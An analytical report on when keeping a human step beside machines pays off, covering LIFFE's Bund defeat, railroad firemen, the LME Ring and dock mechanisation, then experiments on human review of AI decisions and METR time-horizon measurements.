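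LIFFE's ownership may help explain the delay. The exchange belonged to its members, and its shares carried the right to trade on the floor. Sarkar and Tozzi note that members of such exchanges often opposed automation because they would have to learn new skills and their floor business might suffer, so they would vote for it only if the benefits were substantial. At LIFFE, those benefits became obvious only when customers were already leaving. Self-interest may not have been the only reason for the delay. LIFFE had 70% of the market and its floor handled big orders well, so a director could sincerely have believed that the pit was the better system.

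### Why the market moved

Economists who have studied this episode still disagree about its cause. Craig Pirrong of the University of Houston emphasises costs. His paper *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (2005) used records of individual trades from January 1997 to August 1998 to estimate the cost of trading on each exchange. He found that the spread, the gap between the prices at which one can buy and sell, was slightly smaller in London until the spring of 1998. By that measure, the pit was still slightly cheaper while it was losing most of its business.

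In his account, the January fee cut was the deciding factor. In late 1997 the spread made a contract about 50 cents more expensive to trade in Frankfurt. The new fees were capped, so DTB's busiest customers paid nothing for trades beyond the cap, while LIFFE charged 66 cents per contract. Even with the spread, they now saved about 16 cents by trading a contract worth roughly $140,000 in Frankfurt. DTB's share rose by 17 percentage points that month.

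Small savings could have such a large effect because each trader who left took liquidity away from the pit, making it worse for those who stayed. Pirrong estimates that in October 1997 a trade of 100 contracts was about $4 per contract cheaper in London, because the pit absorbed it with less movement in the price. By March 1998, the busiest traders paid about $6 less per contract in Frankfurt on a trade of 200. He had to infer the sizes of LIFFE's trades statistically and thinks the method probably exaggerates these gaps, but the reversal fits this explanation.

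Another of his findings casts doubt on the idea that the better method wins. On days of similar volume, a trade of a given size moved the price in the pit less than a third as far as it did on DTB. If that is right, people on a floor did something valuable better than the screens of the time could. They lost that advantage when the volume went elsewhere.

Pirrong doubts that lower costs would have been enough for DTB to succeed without the banks that founded it. Those banks kept sending orders to DTB while it was the less liquid market, and as late as 1997 German members accounted for about 81% of its volume. An efficient newcomer without such support might never have become liquid enough for a price cut to matter.

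Cantillon and Yin assembled monthly membership records for both exchanges from January 1990 to December 1999, covering 732 offices that belonged to 578 financial groups. Of the 361 groups that started outside both exchanges and later joined one, 285 chose DTB and 76 chose LIFFE. Cantillon and Yin say about 50 of the 285 joined simply because DTB had just opened, but without them the ratio is still about three to one. By comparison, at most 75 groups that belonged to LIFFE switched to DTB or added a membership there.

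Their 2007 paper attributes this mainly to remote access and treats differences in liquidity as secondary. LIFFE members needed staff in London, whereas DTB members needed only a terminal once regulators allowed remote access. Until September 1994, a firm had to have an office in Germany to trade on DTB. France and the Netherlands then opened access, an EU directive extended it across the union in January 1996, and US regulators gave permission the following month. DTB's admission fee was 102,000 marks, and the other costs of joining were estimated at about three times that amount. Deregulation reduced these other costs, so firms that had paid brokers to trade for them could afford to trade directly.

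Cantillon and Yin changed their minds about deregulation three years later, in *Competition between Exchanges* (2010), a draft that supersedes the earlier paper. They simulated keeping the costs of joining DTB at their initial level in every region, and the predicted number of DTB members was barely lower. Dropping the admission fee from the start would have had a much larger effect, bringing DTB to half of all memberships at least a year and a half sooner. They also estimated that trading the Bund accounted for only 10% to 17% of the profit from membership, since members could also trade an exchange's other products.

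The 2007 paper showed that deregulation lowered costs but did not test how many members this brought in, so the later result deserves more weight. But the 2010 draft is marked as incomplete, and its simulation does not account for how fewer members in 1996 would have reduced trading on DTB and made it less attractive in 1997. The draft also explains membership, not trading volume. The size of deregulation's effect therefore remains uncertain. Both papers find that newcomers drove DTB's growth and that German firms showed no special preference for it once other differences were accounted for.

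LIFFE's membership in interest-rate products stayed between 141 and 156 throughout the contest with Frankfurt, so a manager who watched for resignations would have seen nothing wrong. Many members must have been sending their Bund orders to Frankfurt while keeping their place in London for other products. An agency or company that keeps a human step could likewise retain its clients for years while they take more and more of their business elsewhere.

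### LIFFE after the Bund

Accounts of LIFFE's defeat usually omit that the exchange survived. It let outside investors buy shares, became a profit-seeking company and built its own system, Liffe Connect. According to *Liffe story remembering Sir Brian Williamson and his invaluable contribution*, a tribute from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, LIFFE sold that system to exchanges as far away as Chicago and Tokyo. It also captured the market for euro money-market futures within weeks of the currency's launch in 1999. It had dominated short-term interest rate contracts before the euro, so it probably had the advantage in liquidity this time.

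LIFFE reported a pre-tax loss of £22.1 million for 1999 and a profit of £12.2 million for 2000, in results published on Mondo Visione, a financial-markets site. Another release on the site put LIFFE's share of the main euro interest rate contract at 99%. Euronext, which ran the Paris, Amsterdam, Brussels and Lisbon exchanges, bought LIFFE in December 2001 for £555 million (Griffiths, 2003, *Sir Brian Williamson quits as Liffe chairman*).

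The floor traders did less well. In May 1998 a LIFFE spokesperson said that no electronic platform could replicate the pit for short-term interest rate products. In 1999 the exchange announced that it would close those pits too. Traders protested that it was rushing to save money and that electronic trading was still unproven, according to The Independent's *Outcry among Liffe traders as Stir pits close*. The last pit closed on 24 November 2000, and Evans's *There's Liffe, but not as they knew it* reported that its commodity traders faced an uncertain future. LIFFE had used the same arguments to defend its own business and the traders' jobs, but it gave up the jobs when it could no longer protect both.

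### The fireman on the diesel

The fireman on a steam locomotive shovelled coal or ran the mechanical stoker, and maintained the water level and steam pressure. He also watched the left side of the track, because the long boiler blocked much of the engineer's view. Most engineers had learned their trade as firemen.

Diesel locomotives need no stoking, but in 1937, when US railroads owned few of them, the railroads agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on all but the smallest. The concession cost them little at the time. Over the next 20 years, diesels replaced nearly all the steam locomotives, so the rule came to cover almost the whole fleet. Some states also had "full-crew" laws that set minimum crew sizes.

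The union argued that the fireman was still needed for safety because he could help keep watch, deal with minor faults on the road, and stop the train if the engineer collapsed. The railroads replied that a brakeman usually rode in the cab of a freight train and could keep watch just as well, and that a "dead man's" control would stop the train if the engineer let go of it. The union also wanted to protect jobs, which is a reason to check its safety claims but not to dismiss them. Much of the dispute depended on whether anyone else was in the cab, and the railroads had a weaker case on passenger trains, where the brakeman rode in the carriages.

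In 1959 the railroads began a public campaign against "featherbedding", their word for paying people to do unnecessary work. They claimed that obsolete work rules cost them $500 million a year, about 5% of the industry's annual revenue of roughly $9.5 billion. By their own figures, saving that money would have doubled their net income. The estimate came from one side of a labour dispute, and it covered many rules besides the fireman's job, including a pay system from the age of slow steam trains that counted 100 miles as a day's work.

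A presidential commission recommended in 1962 that the railroads gradually remove firemen from freight and yard diesels. A Canadian royal commission had reached much the same conclusion about the Canadian Pacific a few years earlier. The US unions refused, and the two sides went through months of mediation and court cases. In August 1963, hours before a national strike was due to start, Congress passed a law that sent the question to binding arbitration, which it had never before imposed on an industry in peacetime.

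That November the arbitrators ruled that the railroads could do without about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, or some 33,000 jobs. The union could choose which jobs to keep, within limits. The ruling did not apply to passenger trains.

Few of the men lost their work at once. Firemen with at least ten years' service could keep their jobs until they retired, left or became engineers. The railroads could move those with less service to comparable work, while the most recently hired received severance pay. The ruling ran for only two years, after which the union tried to win the jobs back and the parties returned to the courts. They settled the freight dispute in 1972, largely by agreeing not to replace firemen who left, and an agreement in 1985 began to phase out most of the remaining positions. By then the job had lasted about half a century after there was no longer a fire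 to tend, so it had served the purpose of the 1937 agreement only if that purpose was to protect the firemen.

The rule could last so long because it bound nearly all of the railroads. A shipper who wanted to send coal by rail could not find a large railroad that ran its diesels without firemen, and the outside competition came from trucks. LIFFE's customers, by contrast, could use an exchange in Frankfurt that had no pit traders.

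### Work rules, trucks and regulated rates

US railroads' share of intercity freight, measured in ton-miles, fell from about two thirds just after the Second World War to about 44% by 1960. That decline alone does not show that requiring a human decision-maker, the fireman, ruined the industry.

But the trucks that took the railroads' traffic needed far more labour to move each ton. A freight train with a crew of five and 1,500 tons aboard moved 300 tons per crew member, while a truck driver moved perhaps 15 or 20. Trucks won because they could go from door to door on highways that governments built, and the interstate programme of 1956 gave them better ones. They were especially attractive for valuable goods that shippers wanted quickly. Removing firemen would not have enabled the railroads to offer door-to-door service.

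Regulation also constrained the railroads. The Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, controlled rail rates and at times stopped railroads from undercutting trucks and barges. A railroad also needed permission to abandon a line that lost money. Lower labour costs do not necessarily win back customers if a company cannot freely cut its prices.

The timing supports this explanation. Railroads cut thousands of firemen's jobs after 1964, yet their share of freight kept falling, and Penn Central, the country's largest railroad, went bankrupt in 1970. The industry recovered after the Staggers Rail Act of 1980 gave it much more freedom to set rates and drop unprofitable routes. The evidence is imperfect, because other costly work rules survived the 1960s and the railroads also cut their crews in the 1980s. Still, the firemen seem to have been an expensive burden but not the industry's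 main problem.

The fireman's effect on safety is harder to measure. Changes in the number of accidents after 1964 could have had other causes, such as better signals or worn-out track. The railroads never randomly assigned firemen to some trains and not others, and regulators who now argue over train crews face a similar lack of evidence.

### Two slower changes

The London Metal Exchange was still using open outcry more than 20 years after LIFFE closed its last pit. Its dealers trade copper, aluminium and other metals from a circle of red seats called the Ring, in sessions of about five minutes per metal. The exchange added an electronic platform in 2001, and most trading took place on it or over the telephone. The exchange closed the Ring in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in January 2021 it proposed making the closure permanent. Many of the smaller metal traders and industrial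 users objected, and the Ring reopened that September.

The structure of the metal market helps explain why. LIFFE's Bund contract had four delivery dates a year, while a metal contract can fall due on any working day in the next three months. A manufacturer may need to move a position from one date to another, and few people want that exact swap at any moment. Gathering the dealers in one place for five minutes makes it easier to find a match. Producers and buyers also write the exchange's official prices into their supply contracts, so they care about how the exchange sets them.

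The Ring survived, but with a smaller role. After it reopened, its dealers still set the official prices around midday, but the exchange moved closing prices to its electronic system. This kept the human procedure for the part of the day when users valued it most. The decision was also easier than LIFFE's, because customers who preferred screens could already use them without leaving for a rival.

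On the Pacific coast, employers paid dockworkers to accept machines. Union rules had limited the weight of each sling load, required more men than some jobs needed, and made dockworkers unload and restack cargo that arrived on pallets. Harry Bridges, who led the longshoremen's union, came to think that the union could only delay mechanisation and should sell its consent while employers still needed it.

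The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960 gave the employers wide freedom to change work methods and buy machinery. In return, they paid about $29 million over five and a half years into funds for the workers. Fully registered longshoremen received a guarantee against layoffs and a minimum weekly income if machines reduced their work. A man who retired at 65 with 25 years' service got a lump sum of nearly $8,000. Rising trade kept the docks busy, so the income guarantee went largely unused.

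The agreement protected fully registered workers rather than the jobs themselves, so it did little for casual workers, men with partial registration, or anyone who might have hoped to work on the docks later. It also did not settle the matter permanently. Shipping containers spread faster than either side had expected, and in 1971 and early 1972 the longshoremen struck for a total of more than four months, partly over who would pack and unpack the containers. Even so, the employers got their machines more than a decade before that strike, and the registered men shared in the savings.

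The firemen's union also won protection for its existing members, but only after a national confrontation and an arbitration it had opposed. The longshoremen had more bargaining power because their rules could slow a ship's turnaround and employers wanted those rules gone quickly. The firemen's work had already disappeared, which weakened their union's position. This suggests that people who hold a required role will get better terms if they negotiate while the machine still depends on their cooperation.

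### Famous failures and missing cases

LIFFE's defeat is famous because it was unusual. Pirrong expects such shifts to be the exception, and describes an attempt by DTB, by then called Eurex, to repeat its success in the United States in 2003. Eurex offered large rebates to attract trading in US Treasury futures from the Chicago Board of Trade. The Chicago exchange cut its fees before the launch, and Eurex had no group of loyal banks to supply it with orders. Eurex won only a trivial share in its first months. The case shows that an incumbent can defend its liquidity, but it doesn't show that a pit alone is enough, because Chicago already offered electronic trading by then.

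The choice of cases can make collapse look much more common than it is. As an invented example, suppose 100 institutions keep a human step after a machine could do it. Ten collapse, and historians write about eight of them. The other 90 adapt or carry on, and historians write about four of those. A reader would then know of 12 cases, two thirds of which ended in collapse, although the real rate was 10%. Nobody has counted the institutions that kept such a step without trouble, so the four cases here can show how an outcome comes about but not how often to expect it. The London Metal Exchange and the Pacific docks don't correct the bias, since they are well known for their own reasons.

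The early trading screens replaced the shouting, hand signals and paper slips, but they didn't take over decisions the way AI now does. A person at a terminal still decided what to buy, how much and at what price, and DTB's computer matched the orders by a fixed rule. Algorithms that made trading decisions spread through these markets later.

Moving from the pit to screens made traders' judgment more important. Hulse reports that screen trading required much more knowledge of how a market works, while many floor traders just reacted to the flow of orders. "They could be trading sausages," one LIFFE insider told him. The fireman's case is no closer to AI, because the diesel engine eliminated his manual work and left the engineer driving the train. Neither case shows whether a person improves a machine's judgment, because the machines made no judgments.

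## Experiments on whether a human reviewer improves AI decisions

To test whether a person improves an AI's decisions, researchers can run an experiment that compares people doing a task alone, the AI doing it alone, and people doing it with the AI's help. If people do better with the AI than without it, the experiment has found augmentation. Synergy means that people and the AI together do better than either does alone, so testing for it also requires the AI-alone results. Many experiments don't test the AI alone, so they can show that the AI helped the person but not that the person was needed.

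### Better than people, worse than the best performer

In the largest collection of this evidence, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers in which people worked with generative AI, which produces text or images.

Some of these experiments measured accuracy, and others measured speed or essay quality. To combine the results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one into Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If people working alone average 70 points on a test, people with AI average 78, and the standard deviation is 15, then *g* is 8/15, or about 0.53.

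Vaccaro and colleagues found the same average gain for people with AI over people alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, came with a test of the AI alone. In these, synergy was negative. People with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (interval −0.52 to −0.18), a loss of about five points on the invented test. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the loss to 0.20 standard deviations.

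Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had reached a similar result two years earlier in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. The two collections have almost no studies in common, so their agreement adds some support to the result, even though the same team used the same statistical model both times.

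The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination because it picks the better performer after the results are in. If people and the AI are equally good, one will still score higher by chance, and the combination has to beat that higher score. This matters little when the AI is far ahead. A bigger problem is that results differ greatly between experiments, and sampling error explains less than 10% of the variation in either collection. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular hospital or benefits office.

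The 2026 analysis also relied on AI agents to find the papers, judge whether they qualified and extract the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the data from 30 papers. These checks were light for a process that covered 15,495 records. The 2024 analysis, for which people extracted the data, makes it less likely that the automation caused the negative result.

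### When overriding the software helps

In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 on average, but it fell 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI did better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as rules requiring a human decision typically prescribe.

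In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but together they were still four points less accurate than the AI alone.

Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. Out of 100 reviews, the AI gets 73 right and 27 wrong. A review is either fake or genuine, so overriding the AI turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Let *n* be the number of answers that people override and *x* the number of those that were wrong. Then:

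right answers = 73 + *x* − (*n* − *x*) = 73 + 2*x* − *n*

The AI is right in 73% of all cases and wrong in 27%. People improve on that accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases they override.

A score of 69 means that harmful overrides outnumbered useful ones by four. Suppose people overrode 20 answers, eight usefully and 12 harmfully. Their 40% success rate would be well above the 27% expected from random overrides. They would be skilled at spotting the AI's mistakes but would still make the results worse.

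The same researchers ran the experiment with pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. People with the AI must therefore have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment over the AI's, though they did not test this directly.

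It is harder for a reviewer to improve decisions as the software gets more accurate. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer has to find cases in which its chance of being wrong is ten times the usual 5%. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from improving decisions to making them worse after a software update, which makes the error gap in the earlier cost condition negative.

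On these figures, a reviewer who approves every answer also does better than a sincere but weaker one. Approving everything leaves the AI's score at 73, while the people who tried to judge the hotel reviews for themselves lowered it to 69. An institution that measured only accuracy would have reason to prefer nominal review, and even more reason to remove the reviewer, since it would get the same score without paying a salary.

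But the threshold of one half applies only if all errors are equally bad. Suppose wrongly refusing a benefit does four times as much harm as wrongly granting one, and an officer overturns ten refusals, three of which were wrong. An experiment that counted only correct decisions would find four fewer of them after her review. Yet if each wrongful grant counts as one unit of harm, she has prevented 12 units and caused seven. With these weights, overturning a refusal is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in five.

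### Accepting wrong suggestions

In one of the clearest experiments on automation bias, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

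| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 40 suggestions in the main set, 28 were correct, so someone who accepted them all would have been right 70% of the time. Based on the percentages in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time on this set, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Only the very experienced radiologists did about as well as someone who accepted every suggestion.

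These figures do not show how the radiologists would have done on the same 12 images without any suggestion. Because the system was simulated, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the experiment as evidence about how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not about a product in use.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans. When the AI flagged something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Experience protected these readers much better than it protected Dratsch's, but the groups, of about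 three people each, were too small for the result to be conclusive.

A cancer the AI misses may be more dangerous than a false alarm because nothing on the screen prompts the radiologist to look again. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports an experiment by Adnan Taib and colleagues with 60 mammograms. The AI missed the cancer in 14 of them. Radiologists working alone detected 71% of these cancers, but those using the AI detected 39%. On another 14 images, where the AI raised a false alarm, radiologists using the AI correctly dismissed the finding 39% of the time, compared with 21% for those without it.

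The reviewers were still useful in the 14 cases where the AI missed cancer. They caught 39% of these cancers, though radiologists working without the AI caught far more. A hospital that judged its reviewers by their unaided skill would overestimate how many of the AI's misses they would catch.

A better AI can also make a human reviewer's decisions worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave some recruiters a high-quality AI and others a deliberately imperfect one. Those with the better AI read the résumés less carefully and made worse assessments.

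In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested that systems could reduce automation bias by showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. The evidence for showing probabilities is discouraging. In the 2024 meta-analysis, telling people how confident the AI was made no clear difference to the results, and radiologists in a much larger experiment saw probabilities but did not benefit on average.

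### Discounting right suggestions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report that larger experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a revision of a paper they first circulated in 2023. They hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. Depending on the arm, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

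The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, because gains in some cases were cancelled out by losses in others. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. They reduced it when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident, without the AI, that nothing was wrong.

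Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two mistakes by the radiologists. They gave the AI's opinion too little weight relative to their own, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the two opinions as independent, although both were based largely on the same image.

The second mistake matters because agreement between a person and a machine is weak confirmation when both rely on the same evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to three to one. The software detects the same shadow and also gives odds of three to one. A radiologist who treats these as independent evidence multiplies them and gets nine to one, a probability of 90%. The correct probability is still 75%, because both judgments are based on the same shadow.

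The radiologists could use clinical history, which the AI had no access to, and it brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal combination of the two judgments would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. Participants in the experiment did not combine them well enough to get that gain.

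These findings are compatible with Dratsch's, since radiologists can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong. Telling them to trust the AI more would lead them to reject fewer correct suggestions but accept more wrong ones, so they need to know which suggestions to trust.

Regular use changes how much people defer to an AI, but it is hard to tell whether for better or worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They might have learned that the AI was usually right, or they might have stopped checking.

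Some patients had follow-up scans after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. In 54% of these later scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed within 30 days that there was no clot. If all of those original diagnoses were wrong, more than half of the overrides with a follow-up scan were mistakes. But treatment could have dissolved some of the clots, and doctors don't choose patients for a second scan at random. Missing a clot can also kill the patient, so overriding the AI may be justified even if most overrides are wrong.

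### Language models in medicine and law

Doctors have had similar difficulty benefiting from language models. Margondai and colleagues report on a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people online, without requiring any expertise, and gave them four questions, each with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned an OpenAI model that they knew was usually right, and answered again. They scored 55% alone and 71% with the model, while the model scored 75%.

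The results of this experiment can be used to estimate how well people overrode a model. Participants gave 768 answers. The model's own answer was wrong in 192 of these cases, and participants got 72 of those right. They were right 71% of the time overall, which implies that they got about 103 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. So about 41% of their departures from the model's answer were useful, which is better than chance but less than half. Their own judgment probably succeeded less often than this, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

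In one study, half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, but showed no clear advantage overall. In a second study, participants searched the internet to check answers from GPT-4. Afterward, they were more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. Giving reviewers time and outside information therefore doesn't guarantee that they will use them to look for mistakes.

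Some earlier results with language models were more encouraging. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the participants probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that Recchia and colleagues expect to shrink as models learn more. Knowing a patient's wishes, or what a claimant said at an interview, may remain useful for longer, because a model can't learn these things from its training data.

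Recchia's participants were not lawyers, and they and Goh's physicians used models that are now several generations old. Newer models are far more accurate, so people may find it even harder to improve on their answers. People may also defer to these models more often, which would bring the combined score closer to the AI's without showing that the reviewer contributed anything.

### Dividing the work

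In most of these experiments, the AI and the person both judge the whole case, and the person then chooses between the two judgments. This requires people to recognise the AI's mistakes case by case, after seeing its suggestion. An alternative is to decide in advance which parts of the work each should do. That decision can be based on measured performance instead of a reviewer's impression.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out how a hospital should divide cases between AI and radiologists. In their solution, the AI's prediction determines who makes each diagnosis. Most cases go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. Few go to a radiologist who sees it, but many more would if radiologists could combine the prediction correctly with their own information.

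Dividing cases between the software and a human reviewer can produce better decisions than either would make alone. In an invented example, the software is confident about 700 of 1,000 cases and uncertain about the other 300.

| Cases | AI alone, correct | Person alone, correct | Divided, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 confident | 665 | 595 | 665 (AI) |
| 300 uncertain | 180 | 240 | 240 (person) |
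| All 1,000 | 845 | 835 | 905 |

The person is slightly less accurate than the AI overall, yet dividing the work between them produces 60 more correct decisions than the AI would make alone. Nobody has to notice an AI error for this to work, but the AI's confidence has to be a reliable guide to its accuracy. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models' stated confidence was 80% to 100% whether they were right or wrong. In this example, the AI also makes 35 mistakes in the confident group, and no person reviews them.

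A team can also divide the tasks within each case. In a benefits office, software could calculate the payment while an officer interviews the claimant and establishes the facts. The officer would then contribute information the software lacks, like the clinical histories the radiologists had, instead of giving a second opinion on the same file.

There is still little experimental evidence for dividing tasks. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance. These had an average synergy of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss. In their 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results on both augmentation and synergy. But they tested many features of the experiments separately without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more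 likely. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call these results exploratory and want controlled experiments to test them.

Dividing cases between AI and people may not satisfy a human-decision requirement, even if it produces more correct decisions. In the invented example, 700 people get a decision that no person made. If the rule exists to provide a hearing, 60 more correct decisions don't satisfy it.

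### Rare disasters and responsibility

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a reviewer may be worth keeping to catch rare but extremely harmful errors. Experiments of this size can hardly test that. Dratsch's 27 radiologists all read the same 40 mammograms in the main set. If an AI makes a catastrophic mistake in one case in 10,000, the chance that it would make one on any of those 40 images is about 0.4%.

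Researchers deliberately include many AI errors in these experiments. Nearly a third of the suggestions in Dratsch's main set were wrong, and the AI was wrong on almost half of Taib's images. A reviewer who sees errors this often has more reason to stay alert than one who has seen 2,000 correct outputs in a row. Reviewers missed many errors even in these experiments, and they may therefore miss a larger share in ordinary work.

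Most of the experiments are also too short to show how people change with practice. Recchia's participants spent a median of 29 minutes on the main task. Over several months, reviewers might learn an AI's weaknesses or lose the skills they need to find them.

The meta-analyses measure performance on a task, not whether anyone can fairly be held accountable for the result. The 2026 analysis excluded papers that recorded only how people experienced working with the AI. In both analyses, an officer's efforts to listen to a claimant or explain a refusal would count only if they improved her score.

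## AI output, human review and jobs inside firms

The experiments gave each reviewer a fixed set of cases. Inside a firm, AI also changes how many cases arrive, so a reviewer who once had enough time may no longer have it. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where firms adopted AI early and keep detailed records of who wrote and approved each change.

### How long a task AI can complete

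METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) as a way to compare AI systems with people. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as the human time grows. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

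An AI that succeeds on 50% of tasks may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who could tell these groups apart in advance could divide the work between the AI and people, as Agarwal and colleagues proposed for X-rays.

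The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of a doubling every four months. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) released in January take people eight hours or longer. Shorter horizons are uncertain too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4.

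Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not add the same difficulty each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. It was therefore much easier for AI to progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

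*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The rest of its title is a warning that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check but were weaker where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many requirements for a human decision-maker concern work that depends on judgment, and a time horizon measured on software tasks is little guide to how well models do that work.

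### Why the 80% horizon matters more

A firm that lets AI work without review usually needs it to succeed more than half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts it at four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a quarter of the 16-hour threshold.

The shape of the curve shows how quickly the usable task length falls as a firm demands more reliability. Let *t* be the human time for a task, *h* the 50% horizon, and *b* the steepness of the curve. The chance of success is then:

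P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

If *h* is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is four hours, then *b* is 1. The chance of success on a one-hour task is 1/(1 + 1/16), or about 94%. For a 99% chance, the task can be no longer than 16/99 of an hour (just under ten minutes). This last figure is only extrapolated from the fitted curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more short tasks to measure one accurately.

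The reliability a firm needs depends on the cost of failure. At the 80% horizon, an AI fails 20 out of 100 tasks. A reviewer who charges $50 a task and catches half of those failures is worth paying if each failure costs $1,000, but not if each costs $100.

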